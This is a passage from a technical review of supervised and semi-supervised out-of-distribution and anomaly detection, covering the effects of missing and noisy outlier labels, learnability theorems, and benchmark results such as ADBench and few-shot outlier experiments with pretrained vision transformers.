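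The developer needs to know *c* for this. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the detector's output over labelled positives held out from training, since an image that is certainly an outlier should score *c*. On artificial data where 20% of the positives had labels, 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.1928. The average is too low when outliers overlap with ID data, because some labelled outliers then have a *q* below 1. If their average *q* were 0.8, the carmaker would estimate *c* as 0.32, and every corrected probability would be a quarter too high.

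Elkan and Noto also use *c* to correct the training. Of the 100 similar images, 70 are unmarked, and 45 of those are outliers. Each unmarked image can therefore enter the training set twice, as an outlier with weight 45/70 = 0.64 and as an ID image with weight 0.36. The weights depend only on *c* and a first detector's output, so the method needs no further labels. Both corrections assume that the outputs are accurate probabilities, which many classifiers provide only after recalibration.

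Unmarked outliers affect the usual threshold more than the ranking. The carmaker's supposed ID set has 9,600 images, including the 600 unmarked outliers. A threshold that accepts 95% of this set rejects the other 480 images. Even a detector that ranks every outlier below every ID image would therefore reject only 480 of the 600 unmarked outliers and miss 20% of them. With a clean ID set, the same detector would miss none. A small ID set, checked by hand and used only to set the threshold, would avoid the problem.

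Missing labels also distort test results. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that training a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled data can produce an optimal classifier, but its measured performance is biased unless corrected for the share of positives in the unlabelled data. In the carmaker's case, 6.25% of the supposed ID images are outliers. Even a perfect detector would rank a marked outlier above one of these only half the time, so its measured AUROC would be 96.9%.

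### Annotators who miss some kinds more than others

Annotators rarely overlook outliers at random. They are more likely to label an advertising board than a foreign speed-limit sign with a slightly different typeface. If *e*(*x*) is the chance that an outlier like *x* gets a label, the detector learns *e*(*x*) × *q*(*x*), where *e*(*x*) now varies from input to input.

Suppose annotators mark 80% of obvious outliers and 10% of subtle ones (those that are hard for an annotator to notice). A detector trained on complete labels could still recognise a subtle outlier.

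| Image | True OOD probability | Chance of a label if OOD | Learned OOD probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle outlier | 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Obvious-looking image | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |

The detector now ranks the second image as the likelier outlier, although it is probably a German sign that looks odd. Changing the threshold or adjusting every score by the same constant can't correct this ranking. Annotators mark obvious outliers eight times as often as subtle ones, so any obvious-looking image with a true outlier probability above 0.9/8 = 0.11 scores higher than the subtle outlier. Training on ten times as many images from the same annotators would make the detector's estimates more precise but leave this error in place.

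Unequal labelling doesn't always change the ranking. If the chance of a label depends only on *q* and never falls as *q* rises, the product of the two rises with *q* and the ranking stays the same. This would happen if annotators overlooked only images that are also ambiguous to the detector. The harm comes from outliers that people miss but the detector could have caught, which are also the ones for which an automatic detector would be most useful.

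If the carmaker knew *e*(*x*), it could divide by that value. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls these chances propensity scores and notes that current methods either have to estimate them or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. Rechecking a random sample of the unmarked images would give a direct estimate for the common kinds of outlier, but little information about kinds too rare to turn up in the sample.

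### Wrong labels

Annotators can also mark ID images as outliers. Let *a* be the share of outliers that carry an ID label and *b* the share of ID images that carry an OOD label, and suppose that both are the same for every kind of image. An image can then have an OOD label in two ways. It is an outlier with the right label, with probability (1 − *a*)*q*, or an ID image with the wrong one, with probability *b*(1 − *q*). The sum is the OOD probability that the detector learns:

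(1 − *a*)*q* + *b*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*q* + *b*

Setting *b* = 0 and *a* = 1 − *c* gives *cq*, the result for missing labels. Missing and wrong labels are equivalent here only because the carmaker treated unmarked images as ID. It could have kept those images separate as unlabelled data, which is not possible for images with wrong labels.

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the detector learns 0.6*q* + 0.1. Its outputs run from 0.1 for an image that is certainly ID to 0.7 for one that is certainly an outlier. It outputs 0.4 when the true outlier probability is 0.5, and 0.5 when the true probability is 0.67. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.5 therefore accepts some images that have almost a two-in-three chance of being outliers.

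The ranking stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, for example with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, the detector outputs 0.3 for every image and the labels carry no information. If the sum is above 1, the ranking reverses.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, conclude from this kind of algebra that a developer who doesn't know the error rates can still optimise AUROC or the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes. Other measures, such as the F-score (a combination of precision and the share of outliers caught), require the rates. The developer can estimate them from the detector's outputs. If some images are certainly ID and others certainly outliers, the lowest output should be about *b* and the highest about 1 − *a*, though a badly calibrated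 network would give misleading extremes.

A short calculation shows why AUROC is safe to optimise. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 as before. The 1,200 images marked ID then include 300 outliers (25%), and the 800 marked OOD include 100 ID images (12.5%). Some pairs consist of two images of the same true kind, which come out in either order equally often, and a few pairs have both labels wrong. Adding up the cases gives

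measured AUROC = (1 − 0.25 − 0.125) × true AUROC + (0.25 + 0.125)/2

A detector with a true AUROC of 95% has a measured AUROC of 78.1%, and one with a true 90% has a measured 75.0%. The better detector still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from five points to about three, so showing it takes a larger test set. In training, the noise shrinks every difference in *q* to 60% of its size. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, the detector needs roughly 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many examples to learn the same distinction.

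None of this holds if the error rates depend on the input. Suppose annotators mistake 60% of foreign speed-limit signs for German ones, but make that mistake with only 5% of roadside clutter, while *b* stays at 0.1. A foreign sign with a true OOD probability of 0.9 is then labelled OOD with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.37. For a cluttered image with a true OOD probability of 0.4, the result is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.44, so it wrongly ranks above the sign. The error rates look harmless when averaged over the whole dataset, so an audit that reports only the average would not reveal the problem.

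Class-label noise does not change *q*, but it can damage scores that include the classifier's confidence. If half of the German 60 signs are labelled 80, the ideal classifier gives a perfectly clear 60 sign a top class probability of only 0.5. Its *s*₂ score, the ID probability times the top class probability, is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An image with an ID probability of 0.6 and a top class probability of 0.95 scores 0.57 and ranks above the clear 60 sign.

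### Inputs that the training data do not contain

Perfect labels don't help with an input that resembles nothing in either training set, because the formula for *p*(i|*x*) then divides zero by zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the probability is defined only where the training mixture has some density, and conclude that training outliers should ideally cover the whole input space.

Having some density everywhere makes the formula valid, but the answer can still be useless. Suppose that a remote input has a density of 10⁻⁶ under the ID distribution and 10⁻⁹ under the training outliers, while typical ID images have a density near 1. With equal weights,

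*p*(i|*x*) = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹) = 0.999

The input is a million times rarer than a typical ID image, yet the ideal discriminator gives it a probability close to 1 of being ID. The score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, not on how small they both are. Swapping the two densities would change the score to 0.001, but the input would be just as strange.

This can happen systematically. Imagine that a network reduces each image to one number. ID images centre on 0 and training outliers on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal discriminator is then

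*p*(i|*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(4*x* − 8))

It gives 0.5 at *x* = 2, halfway between the groups, and 0.9997 at the centre of the ID data. At *x* = −10, where there is practically no data, the score is even closer to 1. The score keeps rising as *x* moves away from the training outliers, past the ID data and beyond. If the training outliers were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, they would surround the ID data, and the score at −10 would be almost 0. This is the theoretical argument for using broad auxiliary outliers. Surrounding the ID data is harder for images than in one dimension, because even a very large collection of outliers can leave most directions uncovered.

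In remote regions, a real network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate, not on these ratios, because it probably has no training images there. If the densities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ apply throughout a region of volume 1, a training set of 50,000 ID images and 50,000 outliers would have, on average, 0.05 ID images and 0.00005 outliers in that region.

Partial coverage distorts the score less severely. If a rare European sign makes up 1% of the ID images in use but only 0.1% of those in training, the detector underestimates the odds that such a sign is ID by a factor of ten. Odds that should be 4 to 1 become 0.4 to 1, and the ID probability drops from 0.80 to 0.29. Outliers that are ten times too scarce in training have the opposite effect. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and the ID probability rises from 0.20 to 0.71. A shortage that affects all outliers equally acts like a change in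 class weights and does not change the ranking of inputs, but a shortage of particular kinds does, much as selective labelling does.

### Anomaly detection as classification against a reference

The calculations so far describe what a detector converges to, assuming it converges. Learning theory studies whether it does. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that it does if developers can state in advance what they count as anomalous.

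They assume that anomalies are not concentrated. To make this exact, the developer picks a reference distribution μ, such as uniform noise, and a level ρ. If *h*(*x*) is the density of the ordinary data relative to μ, an input is anomalous when *h*(*x*) ≤ ρ. The developer then draws artificial examples from μ, labels them as negatives, labels the real data as positives and trains a classifier. The positives get a total weight of *s* = 1/(1 + ρ), so the ideal classifier outputs

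*sh*(*x*) / [*sh*(*x*) + 1 − *s*]

which exceeds one half exactly when *h*(*x*) is above ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the positives carry two thirds of the weight. An input with *h* = 2 gets 0.80 and passes, and one with *h* = 0.4 gets 0.44 and counts as an anomaly. Bitterwolf and colleagues' result about density estimation and uniform noise describes the same relationship.

Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error on this artificial task exactly when the size of the region they get wrong, measured by μ, shrinks to zero. They also prove that the error of a support vector machine, which fits a boundary using a measure of similarity between examples, approaches this minimum for every data distribution that has a density relative to μ. This result holds when the similarity measure is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, there are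 as many artificial examples as real ones, and the penalty on complexity fades slowly enough.

The result covers supervised OOD detection if μ is the distribution of the labelled outliers. For the carmaker at the border, μ would be the distribution of the neighbouring country's signs, and a suitable classifier would eventually learn the best possible boundary between the two countries' signs. Errors in a region where μ has no probability don't count, so the guarantee doesn't cover outliers that differ in kind from the labelled ones. Steinwart and colleagues also warn that artificial examples not drawn from μ may lead to bad performance.

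This approach lets a developer measure errors without any labelled anomalies, by counting rejected real examples and accepted artificial ones. They applied it to 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records with 12 features, and used uniform noise as the reference distribution. Their support vector machine and a mixture of Gaussian densities made far fewer weighted errors than a single Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine at nearly all levels of ρ. They concede that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, which doesn't use a reference distribution.

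"Eventually" does not specify a sample size, but their companion paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004), adds learning rates. The 2005 paper shows that a small classification error guarantees a small misjudged region at a known rate only if few inputs lie close to the threshold, where near outliers tend to fall. The proof also concerns a method whose training finds the best solution to its optimisation problem. Steinwart and colleagues expect similar results for many other classifiers but prove none for neural networks, whose training has no such guarantee.

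### ID data plus an unlabelled mixture

A carmaker with clean ID images and a large pile of unsorted ones can train a detector without treating the whole pile as ID. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) propose training a classifier to separate the clean set from the pile. This works even if most of the pile is ID, because the outliers are the only difference between the two.

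Let π be the share of outliers in the pile, and let *r*(*x*) be how many times as common inputs like *x* are among outliers as in the ID data. Inputs like *x* are then (1 − π) + π*r*(*x*) times as common in the pile as in the ID data. With π = 0.1, this ratio is 2.9 for an input with *r* = 20 and 1.1 for one with *r* = 2. The ratios are closer together than the values of *r*, but their order is the same for any π above zero, so the developer doesn't need to know π. The best detector for this substitute task is therefore also the best detector of the outliers in the pile, for any limit on the share of ID inputs that the detector may reject.

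Blanchard and colleagues contrast this with rejecting inputs of low ID density, which is optimal only if outliers are spread evenly over the region that the ID data occupy. A foreign sign can fall in the middle of that region, where a single one would look ordinary. But thousands of them make that part of the pile denser than ID data alone would, and the classifier can detect the excess.

The method needs the ID images in the pile to follow the same distribution as the clean set. If the clean images come from summer and the pile from winter, the classifier will learn to recognise snow. The method also needs the outliers in the pile to be the kinds that appear later. Neither condition involves annotators, so selective labelling is no longer a danger, but the pile may still lack some kinds of outlier that appear later.

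For finite samples, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the detector's miss rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times (ε*ₘ* + ε*ₙ*)/π, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of clean and unsorted images. Each ε is a sampling error of the form

ε*ₖ* = √[(*V* log *k* − log δ)/*k*]

*V* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can split in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a modest *V* of 100, a million images in each set and δ = 0.05, each ε is 0.037. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.15 if half the pile consists of outliers and 7.4 if 1% does. A bound of 7.4 is worthless because a miss rate can't exceed 1. Neural networks usually have a far larger *V*, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them at realistic sizes. The method may still work, since such bounds are often very pessimistic. Blanchard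 and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure they analyse may be impossible to compute, and they use simpler density estimates in their experiments.

When π is zero, the two distributions the classifier is trained to separate are identical, so it can do no better than chance. One suggested remedy is to add a small share of uniform noise to the pile, so that the detector falls back on density estimation if there are no real outliers.

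No method can determine π exactly from the data without further assumptions. A pile with 10% foreign signs can also be described as a pile with 20% "outliers", half of which look just like German signs. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of outliers that explains the difference between the two sets, and they show how to compute a lower limit for it. They also prove that no useful upper limit holds for every distribution when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The carmaker can therefore show that its pile contains outliers but not that it contains none, however much unsorted data it collects. Elkan and Noto can estimate the share because they assume that the labelled outliers are a random draw from the same collection, which Blanchard and colleagues consider invalid in many applications.

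### What ID data alone cannot teach

When the training data contain no outliers, marked or unmarked, the guarantees mostly disappear. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study detectors that are trained on labelled ID data and then tested on a mixture of ID inputs and unknown outliers. They call OOD detection learnable if one training method gets as close as desired to the best detector in its family as the sample grows. A single convergence rate must hold for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

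Their first negative result concerns overlap between ID and OOD data. Some faded signs, for example, might look the same whether they are German or foreign. If outliers are rare in use, the best detector accepts faded signs, and if outliers are common, it rejects them. The ID training data are identical in both situations, so whichever rule the detector learns is wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove that when all distributions are possible, OOD detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that can give both answers.

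Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a matching impossibility theorem for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are. Outliers could resemble faded signs in one place and snow-covered signs in another. The best ranking differs between the two places, and ID data can't be used to tell which ranking is needed.

A detector can also fail when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. If there are a million equally common kinds of ID input, a detector trained on 1,000 examples has seen at most 0.1% of them. If it rejects everything else, it rejects at least 99.9% of ID inputs, but if it accepts everything else, it also accepts the outliers. It therefore needs a rule for which unseen inputs are similar enough to accept, and any such rule will fail in some cases unless the possible distributions are restricted. The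 2022 paper proves that OOD detection without overlap can be unlearnable even for a family of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised classification.

The positive results all add an assumption. With fully connected neural networks, or with detectors that apply a threshold to a network's softmax or energy score, OOD detection without overlap is learnable for a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any dataset that could exist.

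If only finitely many ID distributions are possible, learnability requires a compatibility condition. For each ID distribution, a single detector must be nearly optimal both for the ID data and for every outlier distribution that might accompany it. This case is closer to practice, where developers have a fixed dataset. But checking the condition requires a list of the outliers that might occur, which developers of open-ended systems don't have.

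These theorems concern training without outliers, so they don't contradict the claim for supervised detectors. Those detectors keep the usual guarantees of classification when the labelled outliers match those met in use. But for unseen outliers, the labels help only if something connects the new kinds to the labelled ones. A detector trained to reject hedges has no information about Chinese signs unless its features happen to place both on the same side of a boundary. Theory doesn't determine how often this happens, so it has to be measured in experiments.

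*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds the earlier theory too pessimistic and relaxes the definition of learnability. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where the desired accuracy determines in advance how much data is needed, from non-uniform learnability, where the method always stops with a good detector but may need more data for some distributions than for others. It also assumes that at least one perfect detector exists.

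| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either the ID or the OOD data changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
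| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, even if the ID region has a limited size |

The second row corresponds to far OOD inputs, which Fang and colleagues also find learnable with suitable detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri's general method accepts an input only if no combination of distributions consistent with the training data could make it an outlier. When the gap τ is known, the method accepts every input within distance τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID region.

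The region is hard to cover with examples when the data have many dimensions. If it is ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes on the order of 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10¹⁰ in ten, and networks often describe an image with hundreds of features. Real images occupy only a small part of such a space, which may be why distance-based detectors work as well as they do, but none of these theorems assumes that images are limited in this way. Near outliers may leave no gap, and Fang and colleagues do not settle when detecting them is feasible.

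## Benchmark comparisons: how much labelled outliers help

In theory, a suitable supervised detector will do best once it has enough labelled outliers that match those met in use, but the theory doesn't show how many are enough in practice. Researchers can estimate this number by benchmarking the same detectors with more and more labelled outliers. Most of these comparisons draw the training and test outliers from the same source, so they measure how much labels help when the labelled outliers cover the kinds that appear in testing.

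### Thirty detectors with 1% to 100% of the labels

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detectors on 57 datasets. An anomaly is a record that differs markedly from most others, such as a fraudulent payment. Normal records correspond to ID data, and anomalies to outliers. The data are tables of numbers from fields such as medicine, finance and speech recognition. The researchers made ten of the datasets from images and texts, using a pretrained network to turn each example into a row of features. They treated one class as normal and sampled anomalies from the other classes, much as OOD benchmarks do.

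Fourteen of the detectors were unsupervised. Nine were supervised, mostly ordinary classifiers such as random forests and neural networks. The other seven were semi-supervised in the sense that they could learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled examples. Each detector was trained with its default settings on 70% of a dataset and tested on the other 30%.

The main experiment varied the share of training anomalies that were labelled, from 1% to 100%. The rest stayed in the training data unlabelled, so an ordinary two-class classifier has to treat them as normal. The median AUROC at the two lowest shares was as follows.

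| Share of anomalies labelled | Supervised | Semi-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.84% | 75.56% |
| 5% | 72.69% | 80.95% |

With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one, a clustering method called CBLOF, while most supervised methods needed 10% to do so. When a large share of the anomalies were labelled, both kinds performed about equally well.

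The common claim that supervised detectors outperform the others therefore fails when labels are scarce. If the labels are missing at random, the cause is probably the small number of labelled anomalies, not the effect of the unlabelled ones on the ranking, which would stay correct with unlimited data. In a training set with 100 anomalies, labelling 1% of them gives the classifier a single example, from which it can learn very little. A semi-supervised method can also use the structure of the unlabelled data.

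The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the level of supervision. With 1% of the labels, tree ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost had a median AUROC of 76.47%, and FTTransformer, a neural network for tabular data, reached 74.68%. Both figures are close to the semi-supervised median.

Comparisons with CBLOF probably understate the practical value of labels. The researchers identified it as the best of 14 unsupervised methods only after seeing the test results, and none of the 14 was statistically better than all the others. A developer without labels would have had little basis for choosing it.

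Han and colleagues also tested the detectors on flawed data, with complete labels available. When they repeated each anomaly up to six times, the AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16.43%, while that of supervised and semi-supervised methods hardly changed. Many unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being rare, so they can mistake a repeated reading from a broken sensor for normal data. Labels prevent this mistake, and they also helped supervised methods ignore irrelevant features. When random noise made up half of the features, even the worst supervised method lost no more than 5%, while some of the other methods lost up to 10%. Performance also changed little when a few labels were wrong.

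### When the type of anomaly matters more than labels

Real datasets mix several types of anomaly, so Han and colleagues also generated datasets that each contained only one type. They discarded a dataset's original anomalies, fitted a probability model to its normal records and used the model to generate new normal records. They then altered the model to produce four types of anomaly.

| Type | How the anomalies differ from normal records | Best unsupervised method |
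|---|---|---|
| Local | They scatter around the same centres, with five times the covariance | LOF, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours |
| Global | They spread evenly over a range slightly wider than the normal one | kNN, which measures the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour |
| Dependency | Each feature has its usual values, but the features are no longer related | kNN |
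| Clustered | They form groups with the average moved to five times its normal value | One-class support vector machine |

For local, global and dependency anomalies, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method. On local anomalies, only XGBOD beat LOF, and it needed labels for more than half of the anomalies. XGBOD is a semi-supervised method that gives the scores of unsupervised detectors to boosted decision trees as extra features. The other methods that used labels did worse than LOF even when every anomaly was labelled. But on clustered anomalies, the methods that used labels, especially the semi-supervised ones, beat the best unsupervised method.

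Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labels can't represent all the ways an anomaly can be local. Clustered anomalies resemble one another, so a few labelled examples can represent the whole group. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why most of the methods still performed worse than LOF when all the local anomalies had labels.

The theory of the ideal discriminator suggests a further reason. Global anomalies are spread evenly, so the ideal discriminator ranks records by their density under the normal data. kNN estimates this ranking directly from distances to neighbours, which are larger in sparse regions, whereas a classifier has to learn it from scattered examples.

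The argument also works for local anomalies around a single Gaussian cluster. If *d* is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre, the normal density is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2) and the anomaly density to exp(−*d*²/10). The ratio of normal to anomaly density is proportional to exp(−0.4*d*²), which falls as *d* rises, just as the normal density does. Ranking by normal density is therefore ideal here too, and the labels cannot improve on it.

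LOF and kNN did well because their assumptions happened to fit the anomalies. A developer who knows which type of anomaly to expect can choose a method that fits it without any labels. But LOF, the best unsupervised method for local anomalies, did poorly on clustered ones, so guessing the wrong type can lead to poor detection. On the mixed anomalies of the 57 real datasets, a few labels were more useful than any of the fixed assumptions.

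### Counting labelled outliers

The same percentage in *ADBench* can mean very different numbers of labelled anomalies. Labelling 1% gives one example in a dataset with 100 training anomalies and 100 examples in a dataset with 10,000. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, argue that the number of labelled anomalies matters more than the percentage.

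The researchers simulated a factory with healthy and faulty products. The healthy examples form three Gaussian clusters, and the faulty ones form about 200 small clusters spread over a sphere. One version has two features and the other has ten. Because the researchers know both distributions, they can work out exactly how the ideal discriminator would rank the products.

This ideal detector has an AUROC of 99% in both versions. If it raises false alarms on 1% of healthy products, it still misses 7.4% of the faults with two features and 15% with ten.

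Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors, most of which had done well in *ADBench* with few labels. The training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty, and the test set had 40,960 examples, half of them faulty. The six detectors that they call unsupervised trained on healthy examples alone, which makes them semi-supervised in the ID-only sense. Their task was easier than that of the unsupervised methods in *ADBench*, which trained on data that still contained anomalies. Most of the six also used labelled faults to tune their settings.

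The next table gives results for four of the detectors on the ten-feature problem, with 0.5% of the training examples faulty. Each cell shows the range of the middle 95% of AUROC values across repeated simulations.

| Detector | Faults used in training? | About 5 faults in 1,000 examples | About 25 in 5,000 | About 50 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | No | 95.4–97.5% | 96.8–97.4% | 96.9–97.4% |
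| XGBOD | Yes, semi-supervised | 87.0–96.3% | 94.7–97.7% | 96.7–98.1% |
| Support vector machine | Yes, supervised | 35.5–92.2% | 91.7–96.7% | 94.8–97.5% |
| XGBoost | Yes, supervised | 47.7–74.4% | 86.4–92.9% | 92.3–95.0% |

kNN hardly improves because it already does well with 1,000 examples. The supervised methods start out very unreliable, and with five faults the support vector machine sometimes ranked products worse than chance. On the two-feature problem it improved from 15.5–94.8% to 97.6–98.7%, slightly better than kNN's 98.1–98.5% by average rank.

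In this table, the number of faults and the number of healthy examples rise together, so Wheat and colleagues ran further simulations that varied them separately. With 20 faults or fewer, the detectors trained on healthy data had the highest average AUROC at every size of training set. With ten features, semi-supervised methods took the lead at 40 faults, whether the training set had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Forty faults are 4% of the smallest set but only 0.4% of the largest, so the percentage of faults was a poor predictor of which methods would lead. With two features, supervised methods took the lead instead, at somewhere between 25 and 50 faults. Extra healthy examples rarely made a statistically significant difference.

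These results support the argument about counts, but the threshold of 30 to 50 faults may not apply to other problems, because it should depend on how varied the faults are. Forty examples can come from at most a fifth of the 200 fault clusters, and detectors could do well with so few because the clusters together form a regular shape. A factory with a single recurring defect might need fewer examples, and one with many unrelated defects might need far more. The benefit was also small, since even with 50 faults, XGBOD's typical results were less than a percentage point better than kNN's.

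These comparisons choose the best detector in each category by its performance on the test set, which a factory couldn't do. Wheat and colleagues also tested a realistic way of choosing, in which they split the training data into five parts, trained on four, measured AUROC on the fifth and repeated this for each part. With only five faults, each measurement depended on a single faulty example.

Choosing the detector with the best average from this procedure was risky. On the two-feature problem with 1,000 training examples, the chosen detector's test AUROC was between 47.6 points below and 1.6 points above its validation AUROC in 95% of cases. With 10,000 examples, the range was 3.7 points below to 1.3 above. With 1,000 examples, XGBOD had the best validation score in 28% of simulations, more than any other detector, but it wasn't among the five detectors that most often scored best on the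 test set. Developers therefore need labelled outliers to choose a detector, even one trained without them.

### The older study behind the claim

Hodge and colleagues claim that supervised detection tends to do better given complete and accurate data, citing *An Evaluation of Classification and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (Hodge and Austin, 2018). That study compares six fast algorithms on ten time-series datasets, including robot sensor readings, people's movements and ozone levels. All six learn from labels, so the study can't show whether supervised detectors beat unsupervised ones.

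Some datasets had a natural outlier class. For the others, Hodge and Austin used the class least like the rest, such as walking when the other activities were sedentary. Their measure of accuracy was the share of outliers that an algorithm found. It ignores false alarms, which they expected later processing to deal with. The results for three of the datasets vary widely:

| Algorithm | Ford engine data | Ozone, 1-hour | Ozone, 8-hour |
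|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 92.6% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Single decision tree (C4.5) | 70.3% | 18.2% | 26.5% |
| Bayesian network | 80.9% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 24.9% | 90.9% | 91.2% |

Random forests were best on four of the ten datasets and gradient boosting on three, but both almost completely failed on the ozone dataset. The Bayesian network had the highest average but was not the best on any dataset. Hodge and Austin found no simple rule for choosing between the algorithms and recommend trying several.

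The random forest still classified 98.7% of the 1-hour ozone records and 96.1% of the 8-hour records correctly. The percentages in the table are consistent with 11 outliers among the 862 test records in the 1-hour data and 34 in the 8-hour data. If those counts are right, an algorithm that called every record normal would be just as accurate. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a classifier can detect rare outliers.

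Hodge and Austin suspect that the tree methods overfitted, learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new data. They suggest limiting the size of the trees, balancing the two classes or penalising missed outliers more heavily. The threshold may also be part of the problem. A classifier that picks the more likely class reports an outlier only if its probability is above 50%, which seldom happens when outliers are rare. The forest might still have ranked the outliers above most normal records. Hodge and Austin don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the ranking was bad or the threshold was badly placed.

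The study gives the claim only limited support. It shows that a supervised detector can work well when outliers are common enough, but two of the strongest algorithms found almost none of the outliers in the ozone datasets, which also had complete labels. *ADBench* is better evidence because it compares levels of supervision directly, but it supports the claim only where enough of the anomalies have labels.

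### Images: ten labelled outliers

Pretraining on large image collections can greatly reduce the number of labelled outliers that a detector needs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a vision transformer, a network that models relations between parts of an image. They took one already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet-21k and trained it further on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The outliers were images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which are hard to detect because they resemble the ID classes. The researchers reached an AUROC of about 96% when they tried the task by eye.

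The network matched this without any labelled outliers. Its Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 96.23%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method.

Fort and colleagues then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, with one output for each of the 100 ID classes and each of the 10 outlier classes. The ID score is the sum of the 100 ID probabilities, which ideally equals *p*(i|*x*). They repeated the few outliers many times in training to roughly balance the classes.

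| Labelled outliers per class | Total | AUROC, network also trained on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet-21k training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 98.70% | 88.73% |
| 10 | 100 | 99.46% | 95.73% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.67% | 97.70% |

Ten labelled outlier images reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about two thirds, from 3.77% to 1.30%. Without the training on CIFAR-100, 1,000 labelled outliers gave worse results than ten did with it. The outlier labels were so effective because the network had already learned from many labelled in-distribution images to group images of the same class closely together.

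The class labels used in pretraining helped too. Fort and colleagues compared two networks that had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 and used no outliers. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 93.05% for the network pretrained with labels and 88.78% for the one pretrained without them. The method therefore depends on more labelling than the ten outlier labels alone.

The ten images in this test also included one example of every outlier class, whereas the 40 faults in the factory simulation were too few to cover all 200 clusters. The number of labelled outliers a detector needs probably depends on how many kinds of outlier there are and how closely each kind groups together in the features.

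The same method needed more examples for DNA. The ID data were fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Without labelled outliers, a pretrained transformer had an AUROC of 77.49%. With ten examples from each outlier class, 600 in total, this rose to about 86%, and the highest figure was 88.48%. A laboratory in 2016 couldn't have had examples of the outlier classes, so the result applies better to a detector that developers retrain as new outliers turn up, which is one of the uses Fort and colleagues propose.

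Some systems need only the names of the outlier classes. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can score how well an image matches a phrase. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 69.49%. When Fort and colleagues added the names of the ten outlier classes and summed the probabilities of the ID names, the AUROC rose to 94.68%. The detector needed no labelled images, but its developers still had to know which outliers to expect.

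### Text: up to 100,000 auxiliary outliers

Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary outliers for a model that summarises BBC news articles. The outliers came from C4, a large collection of web text, and the test texts came from other news publishers, Reddit and casual dialogues. This is a harder test of labelled outliers than the CIFAR experiment because the training outliers don't come from the test collections. But C4 probably contains some news and forum posts, so the training outliers and test texts may still have a lot in common.

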